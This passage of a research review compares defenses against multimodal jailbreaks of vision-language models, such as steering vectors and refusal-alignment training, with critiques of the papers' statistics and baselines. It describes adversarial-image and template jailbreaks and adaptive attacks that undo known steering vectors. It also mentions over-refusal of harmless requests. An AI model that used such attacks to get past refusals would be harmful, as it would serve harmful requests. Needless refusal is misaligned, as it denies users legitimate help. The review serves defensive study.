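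h ← h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖, 0) · v/‖v‖

h₀ is the average hidden state over many image requests. ASTRA therefore has the same two safeguards as MARS: it corrects the zero point of its score, and it steers only when the score falls on one side of a threshold. But ASTRA removes a direction associated with jailbreaks, whereas MARS adds one associated with refusal, and ASTRA's correction grows with the score instead of switching on at full strength.

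In the main jailbreak test, the text contained the harmful request, and the adversarial image helped it get past the model's refusal. The table gives attack success rates at the smallest pixel change and includes a baseline that used a refusal vector from text.

| Model | No defense | Text refusal vector | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 44.5% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 67.3% | 29.1% | 6.1% |
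| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 51.8% | 23.6% | 4.5% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that steering methods from text models don't work when carried over. That seems too strong, since the text vector cut successful attacks by more than half in every model. They also objected that it raises refusal on all inputs. The results for MARS suggest that this problem comes more from steering without centering, which corrects the zero point, than from using text. With the same text direction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images without centering and 7.3% with it.

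The two studies also tested different kinds of images. An adversarial image has no harmful meaning that a person could see, so a direction tied to harmful meaning may not detect it. MARS was built for pictures that show harm, and D'Incà and colleagues didn't test it on adversarial images. Text directions may suit visibly harmful pictures, while directions from adversarial images may suit attacks on the pixels.

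ASTRA's ablation independently supports centering. Without the correction by h₀, the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL was 50.0% instead of 6.1%. Steering with a random vector left it at 64.5%, close to the rate with no defense.

ASTRA also did well on XSTest, an over-refusal test that MARS was not evaluated on. XSTest contains safe requests that sound dangerous, and all three models scored the same or slightly higher on these with ASTRA. ASTRA helped less against some images that contain harmful text. For MM-SafetyBench's images of written keywords, it cut the attack success rate on LLaVA from 22.5% to 6.3%, but on Qwen2-VL only from 38.8% to 33.8%.

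Attackers who know the steering vector can undo much of the protection. When Wang and colleagues created new adversarial images aimed at the defended models, the success rate on Qwen2-VL rose from 6.1% to 58.2%, close to the 67.3% without any defense. The rate on MiniGPT-4 was much lower, at 13.6%. D'Incà and colleagues report no such test of MARS, although an attacker with access to the model could easily compute its vector.

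### Keeping corrections away from harmless inputs

A gate has to classify each input as harmful or harmless. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NullSteer, which is meant to avoid this step by making the correction shrink to zero for harmless inputs. AlphaSteer had used the same idea in text models.

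NullSteer collects hidden states from harmless image requests and finds the directions in which they hardly extend. These make up the null space. A matrix P keeps the part of a hidden state that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. The update is:

h ← h + λΔPh

The matrix Δ maps what remains to a vector that steers the model towards refusal. Zhu and colleagues compute Δ with a formula similar to linear regression, so that the hidden states of harmful examples end up near those of refusals.

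For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the first is 0 for every harmless request in the sample. P then keeps the first number and sets the second to 0. A harmless request at (0, 5) becomes (0, 0), and multiplying that by Δ gives no push. A harmful request at (3, 5) becomes (3, 0), which Δ can turn into a push. But a harmless request from outside the sample at (1, 5) would become (1, 0) and get a third of the harmful request's push.

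The guarantee therefore covers only harmless inputs that resemble the sample. According to the paper, ordinary performance levels off with about eight harmless hidden states. Taken literally, eight states can span at most eight of the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state. The guarantee would then cover very little, and the good results on harmless tasks must have some other cause.

One term in the published formula also has the wrong sign. It is supposed to suppress directions associated with jailbreaks, but as written it makes the push resemble them.

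On the same jailbreak test as ASTRA, NullSteer reduced attack success rates to 7.6% for MiniGPT-4, 4.2% for Qwen2-VL and 3.2% for LLaVA. These rates are lower than ASTRA's, but only by about two of the test's 110 prompts per model. The models' XSTest scores stayed the same or rose slightly. NullSteer takes its refusal direction from image requests that the model refused or answered, so its success doesn't show that a direction from text would work as well.

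In contrast, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SARSteer* that two vectors computed from spoken requests failed to make two audio models refuse and made attacks more successful. One vector pointed from harmful requests to safe ones, so adding it might be expected to weaken refusal. The other pointed from answered harmful requests to refused ones and still failed. They therefore took their vector from written refusals such as "I cannot assist with that", and removed the part that lay along the main directions of safe requests. The method combines a text direction, as in MARS, with protection for harmless inputs similar to NullSteer's.

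### Text vectors also help with ordinary visual tasks

Text vectors for purposes quite different from refusal also work on images, so a text refusal direction that works on images may not depend on a special mechanism that safety training produced for both kinds of input. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for ideas such as counting and spatial relationships. They used language models that had not yet been trained to handle images, then added the vectors to the vision-language models built from those language models.

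Such a vector can change what a model reports seeing. In one test, the researchers gave PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red" to the hidden states of the image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

The vector for a visual task is the average hidden state of words relevant to the task minus that of the other words in the same sentences. The researchers chose the layer and strength on separate training questions. On CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, accuracy on spatial relationships rose from 76.0% to 83.3% in PaliGemma2-3B and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3-8B. Each gain is 11 more correct answers out of 150. Gains on counting were smaller, at most 3.3 points.

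The vectors also worked on datasets that Gan and colleagues hadn't used to choose the layer and strength. Idefics3's accuracy at counting objects in CLEVR, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Averaged over five datasets and three models, this kind of vector added 7.6 points, while the best written instruction added 1.0. Some combinations did not improve or got slightly worse.

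Directions learned from text therefore seem to keep much of their meaning after a language model learns to process images. The transfer of refusal looks like one example of this, so MARS's success is better evidence that the backbone still works much as it did before than evidence that it has a special safety mechanism for both text and images.

In PaliGemma2-3B, adding the spatial vector to the text tokens alone gave the full gain of 7.3 points, while adding it to the image tokens alone gave 2.7. The vector may therefore have helped mainly by strengthening the idea of position in the question, and less by changing how the model represented the picture. MARS adds its vector to both text and image tokens, so its refusals could also come largely from steering the text tokens.

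## Training experiments that bring image representations closer to text

A steering method must correct the hidden states on every run, and anyone with the weights can omit the correction. Training can build the correction into the model. Xu and colleagues trained a model to produce the same hidden states for images as for their captions. ReGap reduces the distance between image tokens and text tokens before they enter the backbone. *MMAligner* shifts the representations of harmful image requests past the point where the model starts to refuse. Only MMAligner trains on labeled harmful image requests, so the other two test more directly whether refusal learned on text can carry over to images by itself.

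### Training an image to match its caption

Developers usually connect an image encoder to a backbone by training on pictures with captions. The model learns to produce the caption from the picture by minimizing this loss:

L = −log P(caption | image)

The loss depends only on the words that come out, so nothing in it makes the image's hidden states resemble the caption's. Xu and colleagues designed Text-Guided vision-language Alignment (TGA) to add that requirement during training. For each training image, TGA works as follows:

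1. Retrieve a related text from a store, to guide the alignment.
2. Run the image's caption through the backbone and record its hidden states. No gradients pass through this run, so the caption's states serve as a fixed target.
3. Run the image through the model and compare its hidden states with the caption's.
4. Update the model so that the image's states move towards the caption's.

The alignment loss has two parts:

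L_guide = Σⱼ [−cos(iⱼ, cⱼ) + pairⱼ]

Here iⱼ and cⱼ are the hidden states of the image and the caption at layer j. The cosine term falls as their directions become more similar. The pairwise term is a ranking loss that falls as the image and its caption match better than a pair that includes the retrieved text, which is only related to the image. This discourages the model from aligning images and text based only on a loose match in topic.

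Holding the caption's states fixed matters for safety. If gradients passed through both runs, training could also reduce the loss by moving text representations towards image representations, which might damage the text refusal that TGA is meant to extend to images.

The first training stage used 558,000 images, and the second, which teaches the model to follow instructions, used 665,000. Neither stage included visual safety examples, such as harmful images paired with refusals, so any improvement on harmful images probably comes from the backbone's text training.

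### How much of the backbone's safety carried over

Xu and colleagues tested TGA on the same seven categories of harmful photos as before, again counting every non-toxic answer as a successful defense. These are the averages:

| Model and input | Share defended |
|---|---|
| Backbone, toxic text | 33.8% |
| Ordinary training, toxic images | 0.9% |
| TGA, toxic images | 21.2% |

About 63% of the backbone's text safety carried over to images (21.2 / 33.8). The figure is 62% when measured as a share of the gap that ordinary training left open. This is a large effect for a method that didn't train the model on examples of refusing images.

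TGA did best on guns (30.8%) and knives (29.4%) and worst on blood (9.5%). The other four categories fell between 17% and 23%. They include alcohol and cigarettes, so TGA probably carried over some of the backbone's over-refusal.

The 63% is calculated from averages, so the model may not have resisted the same items in both forms. It might have resisted an image whose caption it had accepted, which would count towards the 63% even though there was no text refusal to transfer. Matching each image with its own caption would give a stricter figure, which could only be lower.

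The backbone defended against only about a third of the toxic texts, so even perfect alignment would have left about two-thirds of the images undefended. Defending against more of them would require a backbone that refuses more toxic texts.

TGA retrieves related texts from a store that contains 5,000 toxic ones, which complicates the claim that it works without safety data. The toxic texts are neither examples of refusal nor images, but when TGA retrieves one for a harmful picture, it puts the harm into words, which the backbone can already refuse. To the extent that the retrieved text, rather than the picture, triggers the defense, TGA has the same weakness as steering with captions.

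### Is a larger gap less safe?

TGA's success suggests that the modality gap causes some of the loss of refusal. If so, models with a larger gap should be less safe. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tested this in five open models in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. They measured the gap with the Modality Integration Rate, which compares the mean and spread of the image tokens with those of the text tokens at every layer. A low score means the two distributions overlap. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests from HADES.

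The correlation between the gap and the unsafe rate was 0.71. The gap measured earlier, after the captioning stage and before instruction training, had a correlation of 0.78 with the unsafe rate. The gaps at the two stages had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, so a model that starts with a large gap tends to keep it.

This is weak evidence by itself. With only five models, neither a correlation of 0.71 nor one of 0.78 would pass the usual test of statistical significance. The models also aren't independent, because some are versions of LLaVA that share the same captioning stage. Overlapping clouds don't guarantee matching meanings either, since the image tokens for a gun could lie well inside the text cloud but next to the word "cake".

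Changing the gap on purpose is a better test, and that is what ReGap does.

### A penalty on distance

ReGap acts during the captioning stage, when only the projector trains and the encoder and backbone stay fixed. It adds a penalty to the captioning loss:

L_sim = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

The penalty is the average squared distance between the m image tokens vₐ and the n caption tokens t_b as they enter the backbone, taken over all image-caption token pairs. It starts out much larger than the captioning loss, so ReGap scales it down until the two are about equal and then fixes the scale. The model later goes through ordinary instruction training without the penalty.

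The penalty is smallest when every image token sits at the mean of the caption's tokens, which is a coarser match than the fine-grained one Yang and colleagues describe. For example, suppose that tokens are single numbers and the caption has two of them, at 2 and 6. An image token at 2 matches one of them exactly but has an average squared distance of (0 + 16)/2 = 8, while an image token at 4 matches neither and has an average of (4 + 4)/2 = 4.

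Adding the word "gun" to the caption moves that mean slightly, but the penalty mostly trains the projector to produce tokens that resemble text in general. The captioning loss has to keep the tokens distinct from each other and tied to what the picture shows. TGA has a more specific target, the hidden states of one caption after the backbone has processed it.

### ReGap's effect on unsafe answers

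The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

| Test | Where the harm is | Ordinary training | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, photos from the web | Text | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| HADES, adversarial images | Text | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| HADES, generated images | Text | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | Image | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench, lettering | Image | 30.4% | 25.9% |
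| MM-SafetyBench, both | Image | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep | Image | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | | 50.4% | 44.8% |

The backbone alone, given the requests as text, averaged 12.4%. ReGap therefore closed about 15% of the gap between the vision-language model and its backbone, a much smaller share than TGA recovered on its own test.

The gains also depend on whether the harm is in the text or the image. The unsafe rate fell by an average of 10.8 points on the three tests with harmful text, but by only 1.6 points on the four where the image supplies the harm. In LLaVA, ReGap mainly stopped the image from interfering with refusal of harmful text, and did little to make the model refuse harm conveyed by the image. This is consistent with a penalty that makes image tokens resemble text without giving them the right meaning.

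ShareGPT4V is a partial exception. Its unsafe rate on FigStep fell from 46.9% to 35.1%, and its average over the seven tests fell from 39.5% to 30.6%. The researchers trained it on only a quarter of its usual data. MiniGPT-4 improved most, from 54.4% to 30.1%, but only on HADES. They had trained it on an incomplete dataset, and it couldn't follow the instructions in the other tests. A less capable model may give fewer unsafe answers because it gives fewer useful ones. This explanation is less likely here because the researchers read every response from both models to check that it made sense.

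Two comparisons support the idea that the gap matters, though neither explains why. MoCa, which adds trainable modules to align images and text more closely, was not designed for safety. It still lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate on the web photos by 17.5 points, slightly more than ReGap did, but it hardly helped elsewhere. SimCLIP replaces the image encoder with one trained to resist adversarial changes to pixels. It reduced the average unsafe rate to 44.2% alone and to 33.5% with ReGap. The combined reduction of 16.9 points is larger than the sum of the two separate reductions, and this time the unsafe rate on FigStep also fell, by 15 points.

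ReGap cost little in ordinary performance. Over ten benchmarks, LLaVA's average fell by about half a point, from 47.1 to 46.5. (The paper prints averages of 49.6 and 48.5, which don't match its individual scores.)

### Where to apply the penalty

TGA aligns the hidden states inside the backbone, whereas ReGap works at its input. Yang and colleagues also tried applying ReGap's penalty deeper in the backbone. On the web photos, the unsafe rate was 63.2% with the penalty on the first three layers and 63.5% with it on the last layer, compared with 52.0% at the input. On the generated images, both deeper placements did slightly worse than no penalty.

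This is compatible with TGA's results. ReGap trains only the projector, so the gradient from a penalty on a deep layer has to pass back through the frozen backbone. The ReGap penalty also pulls all of an image's tokens towards one average. This may do more harm deep in the backbone, where hidden states carry the meaning of the whole input, than where the image tokens enter it. TGA instead compares each image with its own caption.

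Applying the ReGap penalty during instruction training gave even worse results. The model could collapse and produce no useful output. Even with a very small penalty weight, the unsafe rate on the web photos was 67.0%, almost as high as with no penalty. Moving every image token towards the accompanying text may conflict with the model's need to answer many kinds of question about an image at this stage.

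### Training requests across the refusal boundary

*MMAligner*, published in August 2026, found that most harmful image requests fell short of the refusal boundary. Its training therefore only has to move these requests past the boundary and doesn't have to match them to any text.

Let s be a request's score along the text refusal direction, measured from the average harmless image request. Let τ be the boundary for image inputs, which the researchers estimate by steering harmless requests until the model refuses. The distance past the boundary is δ = s − τ, which is negative for a request that falls short. Two losses apply to each harmful image request:

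L_lower = log(1 + e^(−δ))

L_upper = max(0, δ)²

The lower bound penalizes requests that fall short of the boundary. The upper bound penalizes those that go too far past it, because a very large shift might leave the model unable to write a readable answer. The total is 0.5 L_lower + 0.05 L_upper. If the boundary is at 6, for example, the losses are:

| Score s | Distance past boundary δ | 0.5 L_lower | 0.05 L_upper | Total |
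|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | 2.01 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 7.2 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The total is lowest about 1.2 units past the boundary, so training moves harmful requests toward that point. The paper calls the lower bound "hard" and says its penalty vanishes at the boundary, but the formula still gives 0.69 there before weighting. This remaining penalty is useful because if it dropped to zero at the boundary, training would not push requests any further, and small errors would leave many of them on the wrong side.

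A second set of losses limits changes to the hidden states of harmless image requests. One term penalizes any change in an individual request's hidden state, and another penalizes changes in the mean and variance of each batch. Training alternates between shifting the hidden states of harmful requests and restoring those of harmless ones.

All of these losses act on the hidden state of the last token at a single layer, such as layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5. The researchers use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They use 200 matched pairs from MM-SafetyBench, and training takes about 0.1 GPU hours. The losses don't use the text half of each pair, which only helps determine the refusal direction and the layer.

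### What the two bounds contribute

After training, three of the four models refused all 772 harmful image requests held back for testing, and the fourth, LLaVA-NeXT, refused 99.2%. Removing the lower bound eliminated the gain in three of the four models.

| Model | Unmodified | Without lower bound | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 25.4% | 19.7% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 29.2% | 25.8% | 99.2% |
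| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.5% | 35.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 61.3% | 81.5% | 100% |

Llama's refusal rate rose by 20 points without the lower bound, even though nothing else in the losses pushes harmful requests towards refusal. Some other effect of the training must have made Llama refuse more often, so the lower bound may not account for all of its improvement.

Removing the upper bound left refusal at or near 100% but reduced scores on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, from an average of 70.7 to 68.4. The researchers also halved and doubled the weight of each bound. These are averages over the four models:

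| Change | Refusal of harmful images | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 70.7 |
| Half the lower bound | 87.5% | 71.2 |
| Double the upper bound | 88.2% | 71.4 |
| Double the lower bound | 99.95% | 65.4 |
| Half the upper bound | 99.9% | 63.8 |

The rows come in similar pairs because of how the formulas work. Halving the lower bound and doubling the upper one both move the point of lowest total loss from 1.2 to about 0.8 units past the boundary. Doubling the lower bound and halving the upper one both move it to about 1.6. Refusal therefore seems to depend on how far past the boundary a request ends up. A request slightly past the boundary sometimes fails to trigger refusal, which makes sense because τ is a median, and half of the inputs used to estimate it needed a larger push.

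The MMBench scores are less plausible, because halving the upper bound lowered them by 6.9 points while removing it lowered them by only 2.3. A weaker limit shouldn't do more damage than no limit, so something else must have differed between the experiments, perhaps just chance variation between training runs. The evidence that the upper bound protects ordinary performance is therefore weaker than it appears from either table alone.

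The checks on over-refusal were small. Refusal of harmless image requests rose from at most 1.7% to at most 3.3%. A judge scored the models' answers to 20 harmless prompts for correctness, and no model's average fell by more than 0.25 on a scale of 1 to 10. The paper's examples of harmless requests, about economic growth and vaccination, have the same format as the harmful ones, with a phrase at the bottom of the image naming the subject. The trained models therefore can't be refusing everything in that format. But these subjects are far from anything dangerous, so the examples don't show how the models treat harmless requests that sound harmful.

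The training also increased refusal beyond its own benchmark. On SaLAD, a set of safety problems from daily life, average refusal rose from 23.75% to 75%, though every individual rate reported is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the sample was small. After further fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary image prompts, the models still refused an average of 83% of the harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench.

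### Matching a meaning and meeting a threshold

TGA and MMAligner both change hidden states so that text refusal applies to images, but they would treat some requests differently. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, a refusal score and a number representing the content of the request, and the model refuses when the refusal score reaches 6. A harmful request has the state (4, 3) as text and (1, 5) as an image, so the model accepts both.

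Perfect alignment would move the image request to (4, 3), so the model would process the image exactly as it processes the text and would still comply. MMAligner would move the first number to about 7.2, and the model would refuse the image while still accepting the text.

This difference shows up in practice with LLaVA-1.5. Before training, it refused only 41.6% of the MM-SafetyBench requests when they came as text. After MMAligner's training, it refused every test request with an image. The training hardly changed its refusal rate on harmful text requests, which rose from 86.0% to 87.5% on AdvBench and fell from 94.8% to 91.9% on Hex-PHI. Carrying over a 41.6% text refusal rate can't produce a 100% refusal rate on images, so most of those refusals must depend on something the model learned from the training set.

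According to the paper, MMAligner restores an existing mechanism without injecting new knowledge. This is plausible for the last step because the training includes no written refusals, so the wording of a refusal and the effect of crossing the boundary must both come from the original model. It is less plausible for the selection of what to refuse. The 200 pairs are labeled to show which image requests are harmful, and these labels can teach the model to refuse requests that its backbone would have accepted.

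Meaning alignment needs no dataset of harmful images and in principle covers any subject that the backbone already refuses, but it also inherits the backbone's mistakes. Threshold training can improve on a weak backbone, which is why it works on LLaVA. However, its results depend on the training examples, and a high refusal rate after such training is a poor measure of how much of the original text refusal has carried over to images.

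### Threshold training with the weights frozen

Some methods pursue similar goals while leaving the model itself unchanged. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAVSP*, trained a border of pixels that goes around every image. They shrink the image slightly to make room, so the border doesn't cover any of it. The training target is a pair of thresholds along a harmfulness direction:

harmful request: max(0, μ₊ − s)

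harmless request: max(0, s − μ₋)

The score s must exceed μ₊ for a harmful request and stay below μ₋ for a harmless one. Each penalty falls to zero once a request is on the correct side, so the penalties don't push its score any further. The researchers added these limits because only driving the two groups apart had severely damaged the model's answers. MMAligner's upper bound addresses the same problem.

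DAVSP sets the threshold μ₊ to the average score of harmful image requests that the model already refuses, and μ₋ to the average for harmless ones, whereas MMAligner sets its boundary by searching for the point at which the answer changes. DAVSP's direction also comes from image requests, 470 harmful and 470 harmless, so its success wouldn't show that a text direction is enough. A separate loss trains the model's output towards a chosen response, and the border is used with a written safety reminder. With this combination, LLaVA-1.5 13B's score barely changed on MM-Vet, from 39.2 to 39.1, but fell from 1,818 to 1,602 on MME, another general test of visual ability.

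Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, trained a small addition to the input, either extra tokens between the image and the text or a change to the image's pixels. Their loss rewards written refusals for 400 harmful images and unchanged answers for 600 harmless ones, without using a refusal direction.

The researchers worded 400 of the harmless examples like the harmful requests. For example, one harmful request pairs a picture of an injured person with the question of how to make someone into this, while a harmless one pairs a picture of an airplane with the question of how to train someone to pilot this. Because the wording is so similar, the addition has to use the picture to tell them apart. The harmful images covered only blood, insulting gestures, guns and pornography, yet the trained model also refused more harmful images from categories it hadn't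 seen. This suggests that it learned more than what those four kinds of image look like, although images from different categories can share visual features.

### A trained steering vector

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, from September 2026, combines steering with training. Its method, SRT, trains one vector and adds it to the hidden states of a frozen model. The vector starts as a difference of means:

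v = mean(refused harmful text) − mean(answered harmful image requests)

The researchers computed such a vector at each layer and tested it on the harmful image requests and a set of ordinary questions about images. They kept the vector that most increased refusal of the harmful requests relative to the harmless ones. The selective vectors appeared at about layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma 3 12B, shortly before the layers where adding a refusal direction works best. SRT then trains the vector to keep its effect on harmful requests while affecting the model's handling of harmless ones as little as possible, both in a later layer and in the model's output.

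The researchers interpret this vector as a form of safety awareness, which leads the later layers to evaluate the risk instead of directly triggering a refusal. The vector comes before the refusal layers, which fits that interpretation. Its selectivity is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the vector for being selective and then trained it to be more selective.

The study also examined 200 answers in which Qwen3-VL had failed to respond safely. In 37% of them, the model ignored the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element but didn't treat it as a safety problem. One answer correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice on changing its parts, a failure that better image recognition wouldn't have prevented.

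Attention showed a similar pattern. At the refusal layers, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention paid to text tokens, while image tokens with harmful content received 3.0% of the attention paid to image tokens. These percentages aren't directly comparable. An image often has hundreds of tokens and a request may have only a few dozen, so each image token would get a smaller share even if attention were spread evenly.

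Some requests are harmful only when the picture and the words are combined. Matching an image to its caption can't be enough for these requests, because an accurate caption of a harmless picture is also harmless. SRT's training examples therefore consist of whole requests.

### Training on answers instead of representations

Training can change a model's hidden states even if the loss doesn't include them. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B to refuse harmful requests for a point or a box on an image. Refusal rates rose by 77 to 95 percentage points on two benchmarks, and by 64 to 85 points on a third that covered a kind of harm absent from training. Refusal of harmful requests for text answers also improved.

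They then looked at where the models' representations of the requests lay. Harmful requests had moved towards each model's refusal direction, most of all when they asked for a point or a box, and benign requests had stayed near the average for harmless text. MMAligner's losses enforce almost exactly this arrangement, but here ordinary refusal training produced it. Since many kinds of training could place harmful images on the refusing side of a text direction, the arrangement alone is poor evidence that training restored a lost connection to text.

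The same words can call for different responses depending on the image beside them, a problem that closer alignment with text could leave in place. A model may miss a dangerous detail and answer, or refuse to write an article condemning domestic violence because the attached image shows something sensitive. *ContraSafe-VL* (October 2026), a training dataset, addresses this by contrasting cases in which the text stays the same and the image determines whether the model should refuse. Training on it improved recognition of harm across text and images in three types of model and struck a better balance between safety and over-refusal.

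## Comparisons of steering and training on the same models

Each repair does well in its own paper, but those papers use different models, requests and judges. Four papers tested both steering and some kind of training on the same models. Training usually raised refusal more than steering did, though the largest comparison used simplified versions of the steering methods that differ a good deal from the originals.

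### An early test on LLaVA

Liu and colleagues compared CMRM with fine-tuning on VLGuard's safety training data. On VLSafe, fine-tuning cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 2.0% when they mixed VLGuard into the model's original training data, and to 0.2% when they added it afterwards. The two versions of CMRM cut it to 5.4% and 3.2%.

The larger LLaVA 13B narrowed the difference. CMRM's single-request version reached 0.8%, slightly better than the 1.1% from mixing in VLGuard.

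Fine-tuning didn't make the models less useful in these tests. The 7B model's score for open-ended answers about images rose from 79 to about 88 with fine-tuning, while CMRM left it between 77 and 79. VLSafe was a fairly easy test for both methods, though, because all of its harmful content is in the text.

### Four steering methods against MMAligner

*MMAligner* has the widest comparison, covering four models (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision) and four steering methods (CMRM, ShiftDC, ASTRA and SafeVLM). SafeVLM moves harmful image requests towards harmful text.

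The researchers also tested several kinds of training. Projector-only training adjusts the projector so that the model gives a stock refusal to harmful image requests, and leaves the image encoder and backbone fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches refusals by updating a wider set of weights. They also tested DREAM, a larger fine-tuning method, in a simplified form because its code isn't public. AdaShield, which only adds a written safety prompt, is a useful reference point.

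The steering vectors, projector-only training, ordinary fine-tuning and MMAligner all used the same 200 training samples from MM-SafetyBench. This training set did not include VLGuard or the jailbreaks. The table gives percentages averaged over the four models.

| Method | MM-SafetyBench, refused | MM-SafetyBench, harmless | VLGuard, refused | Jailbreaks, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.1 | 77.4 | 36.2 | 43.0 |
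| SafeVLM | 56.1 | 84.0 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| ASTRA | 58.4 | 87.7 | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| CMRM | 62.1 | 91.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| ShiftDC | 63.0 | 92.3 | 84.1 | 81.3 |
| AdaShield | 73.6 | 97.9 | 56.8 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.3 | 88.7 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| Projector-only training | 70.8 | 88.7 | 83.5 | 71.7 |
| DREAM, simplified | 91.9 | 94.6 | 96.1 | 87.2 |
| MMAligner | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

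MMAligner leads in every column, and it also did the least damage to ordinary performance. The average score on MMBench fell by about 1% with MMAligner, about 10% with projector-only training and 21% to 32% with the steering methods. (The paper often writes percentage points as percentages, so these may be points. The steering losses are severe either way.)

Another training method in the comparison, which pairs prompts with stock refusals, reached a 100% refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench in all four models. But it also made them refuse many harmless questions, so a high refusal rate alone is not enough to show that a method works well.

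Projector-only training isn't clearly better than steering at preventing harm. It beats CMRM and ShiftDC by about 8 points on MM-SafetyBench refusals, but roughly ties with them on VLGuard and does worse on the jailbreaks. It also does slightly worse on MM-SafetyBench when measured by the share of answers Llama Guard classifies as harmless. In LLaVA, projector-only training raised refusal from 25% to 60%, but the share of harmless answers stayed at 61%. Either most of the new refusals replaced answers that were already harmless, or the two judges scored the same changes differently.

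The jailbreak column deserves less weight than the others. Most of its percentages are consistent with about 177 template prompts, 22 FigStep images and 13 persuasion prompts, and the average weights the three groups equally, so a single persuasion prompt can move a model's score by 2.6 points. On the templates alone, CMRM and ShiftDC averaged 76% and projector-only training 72%. CMRM and projector-only training both made Llama refuse fewer of the templates, lowering its refusal rate from 96% to 75% and 83%, respectively.

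### Two starting points for the same model

The unmodified LLaVA refused 25.4% of the requests in this comparison but only 0.6% in the same paper's paired test, and the choice of requests can't explain the difference. A judge that counts refusals more generously can't fully explain it either, because LLaVA-NeXT's rate also rose, from 4% to 29%, but Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 50% to 37%. *MMAligner* gives no reason for the change.

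The ranking is still valid if every method was tested with the same prompts and judge. The size of the gain is less certain, since MMAligner raised LLaVA's refusal rate by either 75 or 99 points, depending on the baseline.

### Simplified versions of the steering methods

The bigger problem is what the researchers tested under the names of the steering methods.

| Method | Original | Version in the comparison |
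|---|---|---|
| CMRM | Changes the last token, usually at every layer, at strength 1 | Changes every token at one layer, at strength 2 |
| ShiftDC | Captions each image and removes only the part of the shift that affects safety | Uses a fixed vector and no caption |
| ASTRA | Takes its vector from adversarial images and steers only past a threshold | Takes its vector from ordinary image requests and always steers to some extent |
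| SafeVLM | Trains the model | Adds a fixed vector |

(Liu and colleagues list SafeVLM among training methods, so its row doesn't test the original repair at all.)

All four versions act at the single late layer that MMAligner trains, with a strength of 2. At that strength, CMRM overshoots. If an image moves a hidden state by m, subtracting m returns the state to where the text would put it, while subtracting 2m moves it equally far past that point. Liu and colleagues had warned that a strength of 2 pushes hidden states out of their normal range and makes the model malfunction.

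This could explain much of the damage on MMBench. With the original CMRM, LLaVA 7B lost only about 2 points on ScienceQA. It could also explain why LLaVA-NeXT refused 74% of the image requests with CMRM, although it had refused only 30% of the text versions in the paired test. That result is odd because undoing an image's effect shouldn't make a model refuse far more than it does in text.

The choice of layers probably hurt CMRM as well. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, LLaVA's unsafe rate on VLSafe was 4.3% when they changed all 32 layers and 16.9% when they changed only layers 5 to 24.

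*MMAligner* describes the gate in the ASTRA version as steering only when a token looks harmful, but the formula uses a sigmoid, which is never zero. A token with a score of zero still gets half the maximum steering. The steering direction also points from harmful image requests towards harmless ones, which should make the model less likely to refuse, but refusal rose from 38% to 58%. The judge counts bare image descriptions and generic information as refusals, so some of that rise may come from the model no longer answering properly.

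Zou and colleagues and MMAligner both tested AdaShield on LLaVA-1.5, so it can serve as a check on the ShiftDC result. Zou and colleagues used a phrase list and images containing a picture and written keywords. Averaged over eight categories of clear-cut harm, LLaVA refused 87% of requests with AdaShield and 90% with ShiftDC. In MMAligner's comparison, which also covers eight harmful categories of MM-SafetyBench, it refused 93% with AdaShield and 39% with ShiftDC.

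AdaShield did about equally well in both papers, so the different judges probably didn't cause ShiftDC's collapse. The MMAligner paper ran AdaShield from its official code but rebuilt ShiftDC in a form close to CMRM. Its rebuilt versions of ShiftDC and CMRM differ by at most 2.4 points in any model on the three refusal tests, which suggests that the comparison contains two versions of much the same method.

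ECSO also gave a strange result on VLGuard, where it cut the share of LLaVA's answers that Llama Guard rated harmless from 95% to 37%. ECSO steps in only when the model judges its own first answer harmful, so it should leave most harmless answers alone.

MMAligner's comparison is therefore good evidence that its training works better than adding a fixed steering vector at one late layer, but much weaker evidence that it works better than steering as originally proposed.

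### MARS against a trained detector

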